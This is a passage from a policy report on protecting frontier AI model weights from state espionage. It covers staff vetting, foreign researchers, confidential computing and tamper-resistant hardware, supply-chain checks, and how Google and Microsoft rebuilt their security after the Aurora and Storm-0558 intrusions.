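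Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is as close as a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, but doubt that it is enough. They say developers may need government help to screen adequately for people working for other states, and list this as an open question. Their doubt seems justified, because an intelligence service can prepare a recruit with clean finances and honest references, and the evidence against that person may exist only in another agency's secret files, which private investigators can't search.

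Developers could gain access to government vetting through a classified contract, which would bring sponsorship for some staff, or through a new legal authority created by Congress. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests opening government vetting programs to AI developers as a form of voluntary cooperation. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum offers companies help with personnel vetting. Developers can't estimate the lead time for that help until officials say which staff qualify and what the checks will cover.

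### What the law allows

Employment law limits how deeply a company can investigate its own staff. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions an outside background report must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the employee's written permission, and let the employee request a copy. These rules protect people from secret accusations, which may be false, but they could also let a spy learn what the company suspects. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

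Monitoring employees after hiring also raises legal problems. Thiergart and colleagues list California's privacy rules and Illinois's law on biometric data as unresolved. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. Polygraphs also caused trouble among staff at US weapons laboratories. US law also restricts rejecting workers because of national origin or citizenship, with exceptions where another law or a government contract requires it.

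Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive findings and give the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. With either change, the developer would not have to show its evidence to a suspect, but an innocent employee would find it harder to correct a mistake. An appeal to an independent official would reduce that harm.

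Nuclear power plants offer a precedent. They are mostly private businesses, and their staff generally do not need security clearances, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require the operator to vet anyone who will have unescorted access to protected areas. The operator checks the person's identity, employment history, credit and references, and arranges a psychological assessment and an FBI criminal record search. Supervisors must watch for worrying behaviour afterwards. The operator decides who gets access, but federal law requires fingerprinting for the FBI search and gives the operator access to the FBI's records.

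AI developers lack that legal basis. A similar statute would let them search better records without making their researchers government contractors, and it could cover foreign nationals. These searches would still fall short of SL5, because criminal records are unlikely to reveal that an intelligence service has recruited someone.

### Foreign staff and compartments

A citizens-only rule would be simple, but it would exclude many researchers whom developers need. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates the share the rule would exclude, since many foreign-born researchers have become citizens and some Americans studied abroad. Developers do not publish the citizenship of their staff. Thiergart, who has worked with developers on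 security, thinks that the share of non-citizens among technical staff is extremely high and that some of them are irreplaceable.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national with a green card, for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) describes him as an engineer who had attended the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the US for more than a decade. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, an ordinary pre-employment check would probably have found nothing wrong.

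But nationality is a poor guide to who is a spy. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who did some of the worst damage to US intelligence, were US citizens with security clearances. Some weaknesses also have little to do with whom a company hires. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff were raising concerns about its security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

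Excluding foreign researchers could also help the states it is meant to stop. China actively recruits AI researchers, and 72% of those educated in China now work at US institutions, according to figures cited by Just Security. Some of the researchers US developers reject would take their knowledge to a competitor. Most of the people excluded would be innocent, and colleagues who share their background would probably come under suspicion too. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team has called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and argued for a faster route to citizenship.

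Export rules already restrict some foreign staff, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A similar order could suddenly leave a developer without the foreign staff it relies on to run its security.

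Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts, with more scrutiny for more sensitive access. Most employees would need only basic screening. Staff who query unreleased models or test whether those models can help with weapons would get a deeper review of their foreign ties, and the few who could move raw weights would get the most rigorous checks. This seems to be the best compromise available, though it would be hard to combine with a rule requiring the highest clearance for everyone in a Red Zone.

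Compartments limit each person to the information needed for the job, which reduces how much any one spy can take. Restricting access to weights disrupts fairly little work, because few people need the raw file. Restricting algorithmic insights disrupts much more, because researchers who can't discuss a method with the next team may repeat that team's failed experiments. Thiergart considers government-style compartments too damaging to productivity to be practical, and US clearances too slow for the industry. A developer could instead restrict only its few most valuable methods, though it would have to guess which ones those are.

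### Hiring the people who run security

All of this work needs senior people, who are scarce. AI companies now pay former intelligence officers $500,000, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Ma reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. OpenAI is also recruiting from the CIA, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

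These are numbers of people hired, not team sizes, and they leave out most security engineers. In May 2024 Anthropic said about 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas, so the number of security staff may not be its main constraint. People who have defended a network against a capable state are much rarer, and the defence contracting industry is also short of qualified assessors.

High pay can move these people between employers quickly, but training more of them takes time. Developers that hire from intelligence agencies are competing for people the government needs for its own defences and for any vetting help it gives the industry. The government is already struggling to fill posts. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026).

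Developers could train some of their own engineers by pairing them with the few who have this experience. That probably takes years and takes up the experts' time, so it has to start well before the developer needs the larger team. The first hires should include the people who will run the vetting, since other staff can't enter a Red Zone unescorted until they have been vetted.

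## Redesigning chips and servers

The machines that process model weights expose them even when staff are trustworthy and the building is hardened. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but an ordinary AI accelerator (the specialised chip that trains and runs models) must process them unencrypted. Someone who controls the server around the chip may be able to copy the weights while they are unencrypted. Confidential computing is a group of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated while a machine is using it.

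The largest developers already want these features. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI has called for extending them to accelerators, Anthropic has co-written a paper on them, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies them for the highest-risk models. Experts consulted for the paper ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among 68 possible projects, but it had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of any priority in the paper. That score falls as a project requires more effort and as more groups work on it.

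### How confidential computing works

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key into each accelerator, in a part of the chip that the rest of the server can't read. This part is called the root of trust because every later check relies on it.

In secure boot, the accelerator checks at startup that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature. The accelerator also records a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware it loads. These steps matter because an attacker who could replace the firmware could switch off all the other protections.

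The next step is attestation, in which the accelerator signs the fingerprints with its secret key and sends them to the system that controls access to the weights, such as a key server. The key server confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass, so a machine running altered firmware can't decrypt them.

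The accelerator must then block the host, the CPU and operating system that hand it work, from accessing its memory. In an ordinary server, the host can read that memory. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues specifies that the accelerator blocks access before it decrypts incoming data and restores access only after it finishes encrypting its results.

Frontier models are too large for one accelerator, so they run across many accelerators that constantly exchange data over fast links. Encrypting the links stops an attacker from reading the data off the wires. The SL5 draft also requires the accelerators to verify one another's identity first, without relying on the host to confirm it.

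Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two ways of adding accelerators to such a system. The accelerator can support the protection itself, or a protected area on the CPU can extend its protection to the accelerator. The second way probably requires fewer changes to the accelerator, but an attacker who defeats the CPU's protection may then also reach the weights.

### What current accelerators offer

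NVIDIA's newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every data path between them and is the first product to provide confidential computing across a whole rack. Extending the protection from single chips to a rack is a large step because a frontier model's weights are spread over many chips. NVIDIA calls this its third generation of confidential computing. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

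Gekker and colleagues list AMD's MI300 accelerator used with SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's CPUs that isolates virtual machines, so at least part of the protection is in the CPU. They also list Amazon's Nitro and Trainium hardware. The list only gives examples, and Google's own accelerators, called TPUs, are not among them.

A developer that buys Vera Rubin racks still has a substantial software project ahead of it. Gekker and colleagues say that most current efforts protect finished models while they answer questions, but that training handles equally sensitive material. Manufacturers have no common format for attestation. Operators also need ways to monitor a system and investigate a break-in when they can't look inside the protected area.

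The performance loss is also uncertain. Gekker and colleagues say the field still needs rigorous benchmarks across different chips, models and workloads. NVIDIA's older H100 chip can exchange about 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, and standard encryption takes roughly 75 simple operations per byte. By a rough calculation, encrypting that traffic on the chip's main processor would use about 3% of its peak capacity. Encrypting its memory traffic, at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, would use another 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits avoid most of this loss, but engineers have to design them into the chip before it is made.

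### What the SL5 draft finds missing

Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026, when the newest chips NVIDIA was shipping were Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. Blackwell relies on a protected area of the CPU both to isolate memory and to check code. The draft instead requires the accelerator to control its own isolation, so that even an attacker with full control of the host can't override it. This seems technically possible, since a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC leaves the CPU out of the trusted part of the system.

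Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to withstand, although researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections on server-grade processors. An accelerator's cores have to process readable data, so they are an attractive target for someone with laboratory equipment and access to the machine. The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is readable, including the cores and the accelerator's memory.

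A less obvious gap is that approved operations can leak the weights if they run in the wrong order. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might send a block of memory out as a result. Each has a legitimate use, but a compromised host could use them together to send out the weights. The draft suggests that the firmware accept operations only in an approved sequence. Alternatively, the developer could combine many small programs into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or together.

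Vera Rubin's encrypted links address one of the draft's requirements. Link encryption alone does not give the accelerator control over its own isolation, or stop someone who opens the rack and attacks a chip. The SL5 Task Force lists as an open question whether accelerators that meet all its requirements will be available in time.

### From requirements to working racks

A chip project begins with requirements, when the vendor decides what the product must do, based partly on what large customers ask for. In the architecture stage, engineers divide the chip into blocks and decide, for example, which block controls access to memory. In detailed design, they turn those blocks into circuits and test them in simulation. At tapeout, the vendor sends the finished design to the factory. Engineers then test the first chips, and a serious fault can require another tapeout. Volume production follows,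 then assembly into racks, delivery and installation.

Customers have to state their security requirements during architecture and design. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop and that a customer can't influence a vendor's plans retroactively. According to Security Magazine, a review during the architecture stage can catch problems that would otherwise take months, and sometimes years, to fix.

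Only the later stages of a redesign are publicly documented. NVIDIA launched Vera Rubin in January 2026 and promised availability from partners in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Tech Edition reported in June that it had entered production, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported the start of shipments in August. 박's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026) reports that by 1 December NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, its fastest ramp ever. Even with that ramp, 11 months passed between the launch and the 1,000-rack rate.

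All the slow design work came before the launch. A developer that contacted NVIDIA the day the SL5 draft appeared would have been too late to change the design of Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA had already announced, and may have been too late for the next generation as well.

Signal Integrity Journal reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described an "annual cadence" of new generations. A missing feature can still take more than a year to arrive. If a vendor fixes its requirements *F* years before first shipments and releases a generation every *G* years, a new request waits between *F* and *F* + *G* years. For example, if *F* were three years and *G* were one, a request that arrived just before the deadline would wait three years, and one that arrived just after it would wait four. Releasing generations more often reduces *G* but not *F*. *G* can also grow. Shilov (2026), in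 *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, describes a rumoured delay of the next rack design, Kyber NVL144, from 2027 to 2028, which Huang did not address.

A vendor can make some improvements after tapeout by signing and distributing new firmware for the small general-purpose processors inside an accelerator. New firmware might tighten the rules on which operations a chip accepts, but it can't add a tamper sensor or an encryption circuit that the chip doesn't have. The vendor has to add those features in a later generation.

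### Replacing the installed fleet

After a better chip goes on sale, a developer still has to obtain enough units. Vera Rubin generated $20 billion of NVIDIA's $115.8 billion revenue, or about 17%, in the quarter the company reported in November 2026 (Shilov, 2026). Much of the new capacity bought that quarter therefore probably lacked the newest protections.

At 1,000 racks a month, NVIDIA ships about 72,000 Vera Rubin accelerators. A developer with, for illustration, one million accelerators would need all of that supply for 14 months to replace its fleet. With a tenth of the supply, it would need more than 11 years, and NVIDIA would have released many newer generations by then.

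The SL5 draft requires these features only for accelerators inside Weight Enclaves, so the developer can avoid most of this delay by protecting only those machines. If 50,000 accelerators are enough to run the dangerous model, the developer needs about 700 racks, which a tenth of current output would supply in seven months. Training the next frontier model may take far more accelerators, so a developer might be able to run a dangerous model securely well before it can train one securely.

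Installation can be fairly quick. 박 reports that NVIDIA and Foxconn plan to sell containers with seven racks and their cooling already assembled. NVIDIA says these could cut construction on a prepared site from about six months to as little as 14 days. Preparing a secure site takes longer, and the site still needs a grid connection and shielded walls.

### Sealed enclosures

A developer that can't get tamper protection inside the chip could put the chip in a tamper-responsive enclosure, which has a fine mesh of conductors in its walls. Sensors continuously measure the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through the wall. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages or radiation, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone disconnects the power.

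When the sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit erases the cryptographic keys that encrypt the weights. A typical key is 32 bytes, so erasing it is almost instant, whereas overwriting a terabyte of weights takes much longer. Without the keys, the stored weights are useless to the thief. The system also has to clear the accelerators' working memory, where the weights may be readable.

Small devices of this kind have protected cryptographic keys for decades. The US government's standard for them, FIPS 140, has four levels, and very few products have reached the top one. Gekker and colleagues note that the current version was not explicitly designed to resist state attackers. They cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The estimates come from a 2023 book chapter, and the remaining time is shorter now only if someone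 has been working on it since then.

The larger problem is adapting the design to AI hardware. A device that stores keys gives off little heat, while one NVIDIA B200 accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts. A rack of 72 would produce about 86 kilowatts. Air or liquid has to carry this heat out through the enclosure's protected wall, and each opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Engineers could keep one loop of liquid entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. This avoids open pipes but adds parts that can fail.

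Repair is also difficult, because opening the enclosure triggers the alarm. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed rack of 72 has only about a 2% chance of getting through a year without a failure, and loses three or four chips on average. The operator could reserve eight of the 72 as spares and leave the rack sealed for about two years, but those expensive chips would start out idle. Sealing each chip or tray separately makes repairs cheaper but requires an enclosure designed to fit one particular product closely.

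False alarms matter at this scale too. If each of 1,000 enclosures raised one false alarm every ten years, the operator would face about two a week. The weights would survive on other machines, but a training run that depends on all the enclosures at once might stop at every alarm. An operator under pressure to finish training would be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive.

A less demanding design uses seals and cameras to show that someone has tampered with the hardware, but doesn't erase anything. It is probably quicker to build, because it needs no battery or erasing circuit. It may deter an employee who expects to be caught, but it doesn't protect the weights from a thief who is willing to leave evidence.

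### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues also propose a more radical design called the secure weight module. This sealed device would store the weights and do all the computation with them. It would accept only a few fixed commands, such as a request to run the model on some text. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy memory.

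The argument for a module with few parts is that it has fewer places for a flaw, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that its design is sound. Gekker and colleagues say that even advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromises it. If there are 40 such components and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is about 33%.

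Inside the proposed module, the weights sit in a store that the operator can write to only once. Fixed pathways carry them to the computing circuits and keep them out of the area that holds inputs and outputs. A separate monitor checks that the chip is performing only valid operations. The designers would aim to keep the performance loss below 10%.

No such module exists yet, and Gekker and colleagues think the complete version is several years from production. The proposed design runs finished models, so it would offer little help during training, when the weights change constantly. Even a perfect module would send out answers, and an attacker who collected enough of them could train a model to imitate the original. The module could restrict its answers, for example by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but that would make it less useful to legitimate users.

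Government support could speed up both enclosures and modules. Nevo notes that the US government has kept some anti-tamper technology from industry because it is sensitive, and proposes that the government license or release what it can. Nevo also wants public research funding to bring new hardware to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 out of 9, at which the parts work together in realistic test conditions. A developer would still have to wait for someone to turn the result into a product and manufacture it.

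### Checking the hardware supply chain

All these protections depend on the factory building what the designer intended. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. The SL5 draft therefore also applies to suppliers. The developer keeps an inventory of them, writes security requirements into contracts, makes sure that subcontractors accept the same terms, and screens outside engineers who can influence critical components.

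Before accepting a delivery, the developer tests a sample of the accelerators. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If an attacker has altered 1% of a large delivery, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. But if the attacker has altered one chip in 10,000, that chance falls to 3%. Even when the sample includes an altered chip, functional tests may not reveal a well-hidden backdoor.

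Tracking individual parts would help against targeted tampering. Nevo proposes that the Commerce Department map the supply chain for each component from manufacture to deployment, including shipping routes, and that the government consider lists of trusted suppliers. Common standards for this are still at an early stage. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards* (Rekhi, Goren and Guo, 2026) summarises a January 2026 meeting where participants called for shared ways of establishing trust in hardware and for pilot programs with chips of traceable origin.

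These checks add less to the lead time if the developer prepares them while it waits for the hardware. If it writes the tests only when the racks arrive, expensive machines will sit idle. The developer has to settle contract terms even earlier, because a supplier has little reason to reveal its subcontractors after it has been paid.

### Comparing the routes

A developer has four main ways to close the gaps that the SL5 draft identifies. The three-year and four-year figures in the table come from the illustration above.

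| Route | Wait before the first protected machines | What it could protect against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict which code may run | Software work only, on existing chips | Harmful combinations of approved operations | Slows some research |
| Put existing chips in sealed enclosures | 18 months to 4 years for the tamper resistance (Gekker and colleagues) | Physical attack | Cooling and repair |
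| Influence a vendor's next open generation | 3 to 4 years (illustrative) | All the chip-level gaps | The vendor may refuse |
| Design a new chip | At least 3 years (illustrative) | All the chip-level gaps | Needs a chip design team |

Restricting code saves the most time. Thiergart and colleagues say that fused kernels need no help from a vendor but may be complicated to implement. They leave open whether such methods will work for training and for research on a model's internal workings. Their draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher who wants to examine the weights must write a program, have it tested and signed, and wait for the result. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights can run elsewhere on the protected network with fewer restrictions. Restricting code leaves the accelerator dependent on the CPU for isolation and doesn't protect against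 physical attack.

Sealed, tamper-resistant enclosures come next. A program that starts in January 2027 would have them between mid-2028 and the start of 2031, if the estimates from 2023 also hold for hot, tightly packed accelerators. That is doubtful, so the later date seems more realistic. Until then, the hardened building's guards and alarms substitute for the enclosure's mesh, but they give no protection against an employee who is allowed inside.

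Designing a chip in-house probably saves no time compared with persuading a vendor to change one, since the new chip passes through the same stages, but it gives the developer control over what the chip includes. Companies such as Google and Amazon already design accelerators and can add a requirement to their next generation. A developer without a design team must first hire one. Any company that uses an outside factory still has to trust that factory.

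Gekker and colleagues report that businesses and governments increasingly want proof that a cloud provider can't read their data, which gives NVIDIA and AMD a commercial reason to improve isolation and attestation. Far fewer customers need a chip that resists a foreign intelligence service with physical access. One developer's request for such a chip might not justify the cost, so developers would probably do better to agree on a set of requirements and present it together. NIST (2026) lists procurement requirements and industry consortia among the workshop's recommendations for strengthening supply chains, and both could also create demand for tamper protection.

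On these figures, if a developer sent its requirements to vendors in January 2027, the first chips built to meet them would arrive in 2030 or 2031, after the Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. To meet the target, a developer has to rely on restricted code, the hardened building and whatever features vendors have already designed into their next generations. It should still send its requirements now, because each year's delay moves the first suitable chip back by about a year, and writing the request takes very little work.

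## How Google and Microsoft rebuilt security after state intrusions

A developer that has to wait years for suitable chips can start improving its logins, networks and software immediately. Google and Microsoft each rebuilt theirs after hackers linked to a foreign state broke in. Both had plenty of money and engineers, so their records are good evidence of how fast such work can go.

The same hackers may have carried out both break-ins. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Google has linked Storm-0558, the Chinese group that broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023, to the hackers who broke into Google in 2009. The Board, a US body with members from government and industry, took evidence from both companies, so its report also allows some comparison between them.

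### Google after Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack that was part of a campaign later known as Operation Aurora. It disclosed the attack on 12 January 2010. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the hackers stole intellectual property and targeted at least 20 other large companies. They also wanted access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two accounts and saw little beyond subject lines. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the group behind the campaign looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and where companies kept their login keys.

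Google had already made some improvements to its infrastructure when it disclosed the attack, about four weeks after detecting it. It didn't list the improvements, so it is hard to judge how much they covered.

The deeper changes, including one to Google's identity system, took much longer. When someone logs in, the system issues a token, a small piece of signed data that other services accept as proof of the person's identity. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for other people. Google switched as far as possible to tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token fails even if its signature is correct, because it isn't in the database. Google also automated the replacement of signing keys where it could, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

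The other large change was BeyondCorp, a security model that gives a computer no trust for being on the office network. Google's *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* dates it back to 2010. Most companies relied on a firewall around an internal network and largely trusted any computer inside it. Ward (2014) points out in *BeyondCorp* that an attacker who gets past the firewall can then reach everything else relatively easily.

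*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system controls access to applications. An inventory service collects data on every device, such as whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest security patches. Another program uses this data to assign the device a trust tier, and each application requires a minimum tier. When an employee opens an application, a gateway checks the person's identity, the device's certificate and its tier, and then allows or refuses the request. The check is the same in the office and in a café. If a laptop misses a critical patch, its tier drops, usually within a second of the inventory receiving that information. The laptop can then reach only the services that would repair it.

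### Moving Google's staff

Heather Adkins, Google's director of information security, told Naraine (2021) in *Q&A* that the change took Google ten years and the company was inventing a lot of things at the beginning.

Google first had to audit its whole fleet of devices before BeyondCorp went live (Google, 2019). The inventory drew on more than 15 data sources, many of which had no identifier in common. One system might record a laptop's serial number, another its hard drive's serial number, and a third only the fingerprint of its certificate. Repairs made this worse because technicians moved parts between machines, and sometimes someone had to inspect the computer in person to correct the record. Google also had to redefine job roles to work out who needed access to things like source code, according to eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*.

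*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google next changed its network, installing a certificate on each device and reconfiguring its network switches to check it. This took years, and it was several more before the trust tiers could determine which part of the network a device joined.

Google started moving people before all of this was finished. It built a new, restricted network in its final form and moved devices across in batches. Tightening the old network step by step would have been harder to coordinate, and each step could have broken tools that staff were using. While an employee's computer was still on the old network, a program on it recorded any traffic that the new network would block. Google automatically moved computers that produced no such traffic, and engineers fixed the applications that produced it on the others. Through the logs, Google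 also found services that it had supposedly shut down but that were still running for no clear purpose.

Most of Google's internal applications ran in a web browser, which helped a great deal. Google put them behind one central gateway, the access proxy, partly because changing each application separately would have slowed product launches (Cittadini, Beyer and Saltonstall, 2016). With these applications behind the proxy, the automatic process moved more than half of the company's devices within a year.

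The remaining devices were harder to move because some engineering design programs depended on shared network drives, and other tools had to contact licence servers that the new network blocked. Google built encrypted tunnels for some of these and gave others temporary exceptions. Peck and colleagues say that an essential service got an exception only if its owners had a concrete plan to comply. Software assigned each exception a named owner and an expiry date. In *BeyondCorp*, King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) regard completely uniform deployment as a myth, but they treat an exception that people keep renewing as a sign that the control itself needs a redesign.

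For a while Google kept adding to its backlog, because new devices went onto the old network until someone had analysed them, and staff who had not yet moved could still build tools that would fail on the new, restricted network. Google eventually reversed the default, one site at a time, putting every device on the restricted network unless its user had an exception.

The disruption to staff was small. BeyondCorp's share of all technical support issues fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and Peck and colleagues report 30% fewer issues than for similar changes at Google. These figures come from Google's own staff and measure inconvenience, not how well BeyondCorp keeps out state attackers.

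### Security keys and controls on code

BeyondCorp must reliably identify who is logging in. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists hardware-backed two-factor login among the changes Google made after Aurora, and Adkins confirmed in a November 2025 Google podcast that the company uses hardware security keys. A security key is a small device that signs a challenge tied to the genuine website. An attacker with a fake login page can take a one-time code that an employee types there and use it on the real site, but can't do the same with a security key's response.

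A company can buy security keys and hand them out within weeks. It takes longer to make every login route accept them and to shut down the routes that don't. A central proxy shortens this work, because a rule enforced there covers every application behind it.

Controls on code are less uniform. With code signing, a computer refuses to run any program that lacks an approved signature. King and colleagues generally prefer lists of permitted software to lists of banned software, since a company can define what its staff need but can't list every possible threat. They found that Google's ChromeOS controlled software well, while Linux had no built-in way to prevent malware. This is a problem for AI developers, whose training clusters mostly run Linux.

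A signature shows only that someone approved a program, and the approval could still have been a mistake. Adkins points out in the Google podcast that having a second engineer review each change guards against both malicious employees and typing mistakes. An AI developer can quickly require this review for the few programs that handle model weights.

Google tends to run a new control in monitor mode first, so that it records violations without blocking anything. It also tests controls on groups that are likely to have trouble with them. For example, hardware engineers might test a program that audits USB devices, because they plug in unusual equipment. This testing delays the control's protection, but staff are less likely to look for ways round a control that works on the first day.

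### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Microsoft designed the identity system for its consumer accounts more than 20 years ago, and engineers replaced its signing keys by hand. The company automated this for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not by 2023. It planned to retire one consumer key, created in 2016, in March 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft postponed this because securing the consumer key systems proved harder than expected. The same year, a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage, and Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

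Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. The engineer's computer was already compromised when Microsoft issued the login details that let it connect to the network. Microsoft suspects this intrusion led to the theft of the key but has no direct evidence. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months after discovering the 2023 intrusion it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

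In May 2023 the group began forging tokens with the key. A consumer key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let this one work for business email too. The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. State Department analysts noticed the intrusion on 15 June through alerts they had written themselves. The alerts used detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

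The State Department alerted Microsoft to the intrusion on 16 June. By 3 July, 17 days later, Microsoft had revoked the key, fixed the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The key was by then 27 months past its planned retirement. Microsoft had put off retiring it because of the trouble with its consumer key systems, not because revoking a key took long, and the outage had given it good reason to fear another. Once Microsoft knew that spies were using the key, leaving it active was clearly worse than any disruption.

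### The Review Board's findings and a second intrusion

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Its comparison with other cloud providers makes this more convincing, since it is easy to call a failure preventable in hindsight and the Board accepts that any one of Microsoft's mistakes might be understandable. After Aurora, the other major providers redesigned their identity systems to resist this kind of attack, while Microsoft gave too little priority to replacing its old one. Each control the Board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers. Replacing keys every month, for example, would have made a key from 2016 useless long before 2023.

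The Board advised Microsoft's chief executive to publish a reform plan with specific dates. It also suggested that the company consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, had told all staff in 2002 to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted, but the Board found that the company had since drifted away from that principle. A company can therefore have to repeat much of a security overhaul it has already finished.

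In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another group, Midnight Blizzard, had broken into senior employees' corporate email accounts. The US government attributes the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In March Microsoft added that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. Microsoft had announced its reform program, the Secure Future Initiative, only in November 2023, so the breach is weak evidence about whether the program works. But it does show that other states keep attacking while a company is repairing the damage from a first intrusion.

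### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft published its first SFI progress report in 2024. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim that this was the largest security engineering effort in history, because Microsoft had halted development of its core products during the drive that followed Gates's email but had not done so this time. Thurrott still thought Microsoft seemed sincere about doing better.

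By the second report, in April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the program, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). The program had 28 objectives at that point, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). Cyber Security News' *Microsoft’s Secure Future Initiative* adds that every employee now had a security priority tied to their performance review. Performance reviews usually affect pay, so this gives engineers a reason to work on security even when a product deadline is close, though how strong a reason depends on how much weight managers give that priority.

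In its third report, in November 2025, Microsoft said it had made significant progress on protecting signing keys but had not finished the work, more than two years after the theft. In a February notice, Microsoft (2026) reported that the equivalent of 35,000 engineers were working on the security effort, so it had not shrunk.

The fourth report, in July 2026, is the latest. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) gives these figures:

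| Measure | Reported by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Combinations of user and device with phishing-resistant login | 99.97% |
| Isolation of login credentials between separate environments | 98.7% |
| Software build pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | 83% |
| Resources with public access removed | More than 732,000 |
| Unused applications shut down | 1.4 million |

The 1.4 million unused applications show how much an old company can accumulate without noticing. The high percentages are impressive but need careful interpretation, because attackers look for the remaining weaknesses, and Storm-0558 needed only one key. If Microsoft hypothetically had 500,000 combinations of user and device, 0.03% would be 150 weak ones.

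Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. If the program still has 28 objectives, the other ten have not made significant progress after 32 months. Microsoft also aims to move its critical products to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029. It warns that attackers can already copy encrypted data and keep it until they can decrypt it, so anything they copy before the change stays at risk.

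Microsoft reported all of these figures itself, and they mostly count controls put in place, not attacks stopped. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, check each year which controls the large cloud providers use and publish the results. An outside check like this would be better evidence.

### Why some changes took weeks and others took years

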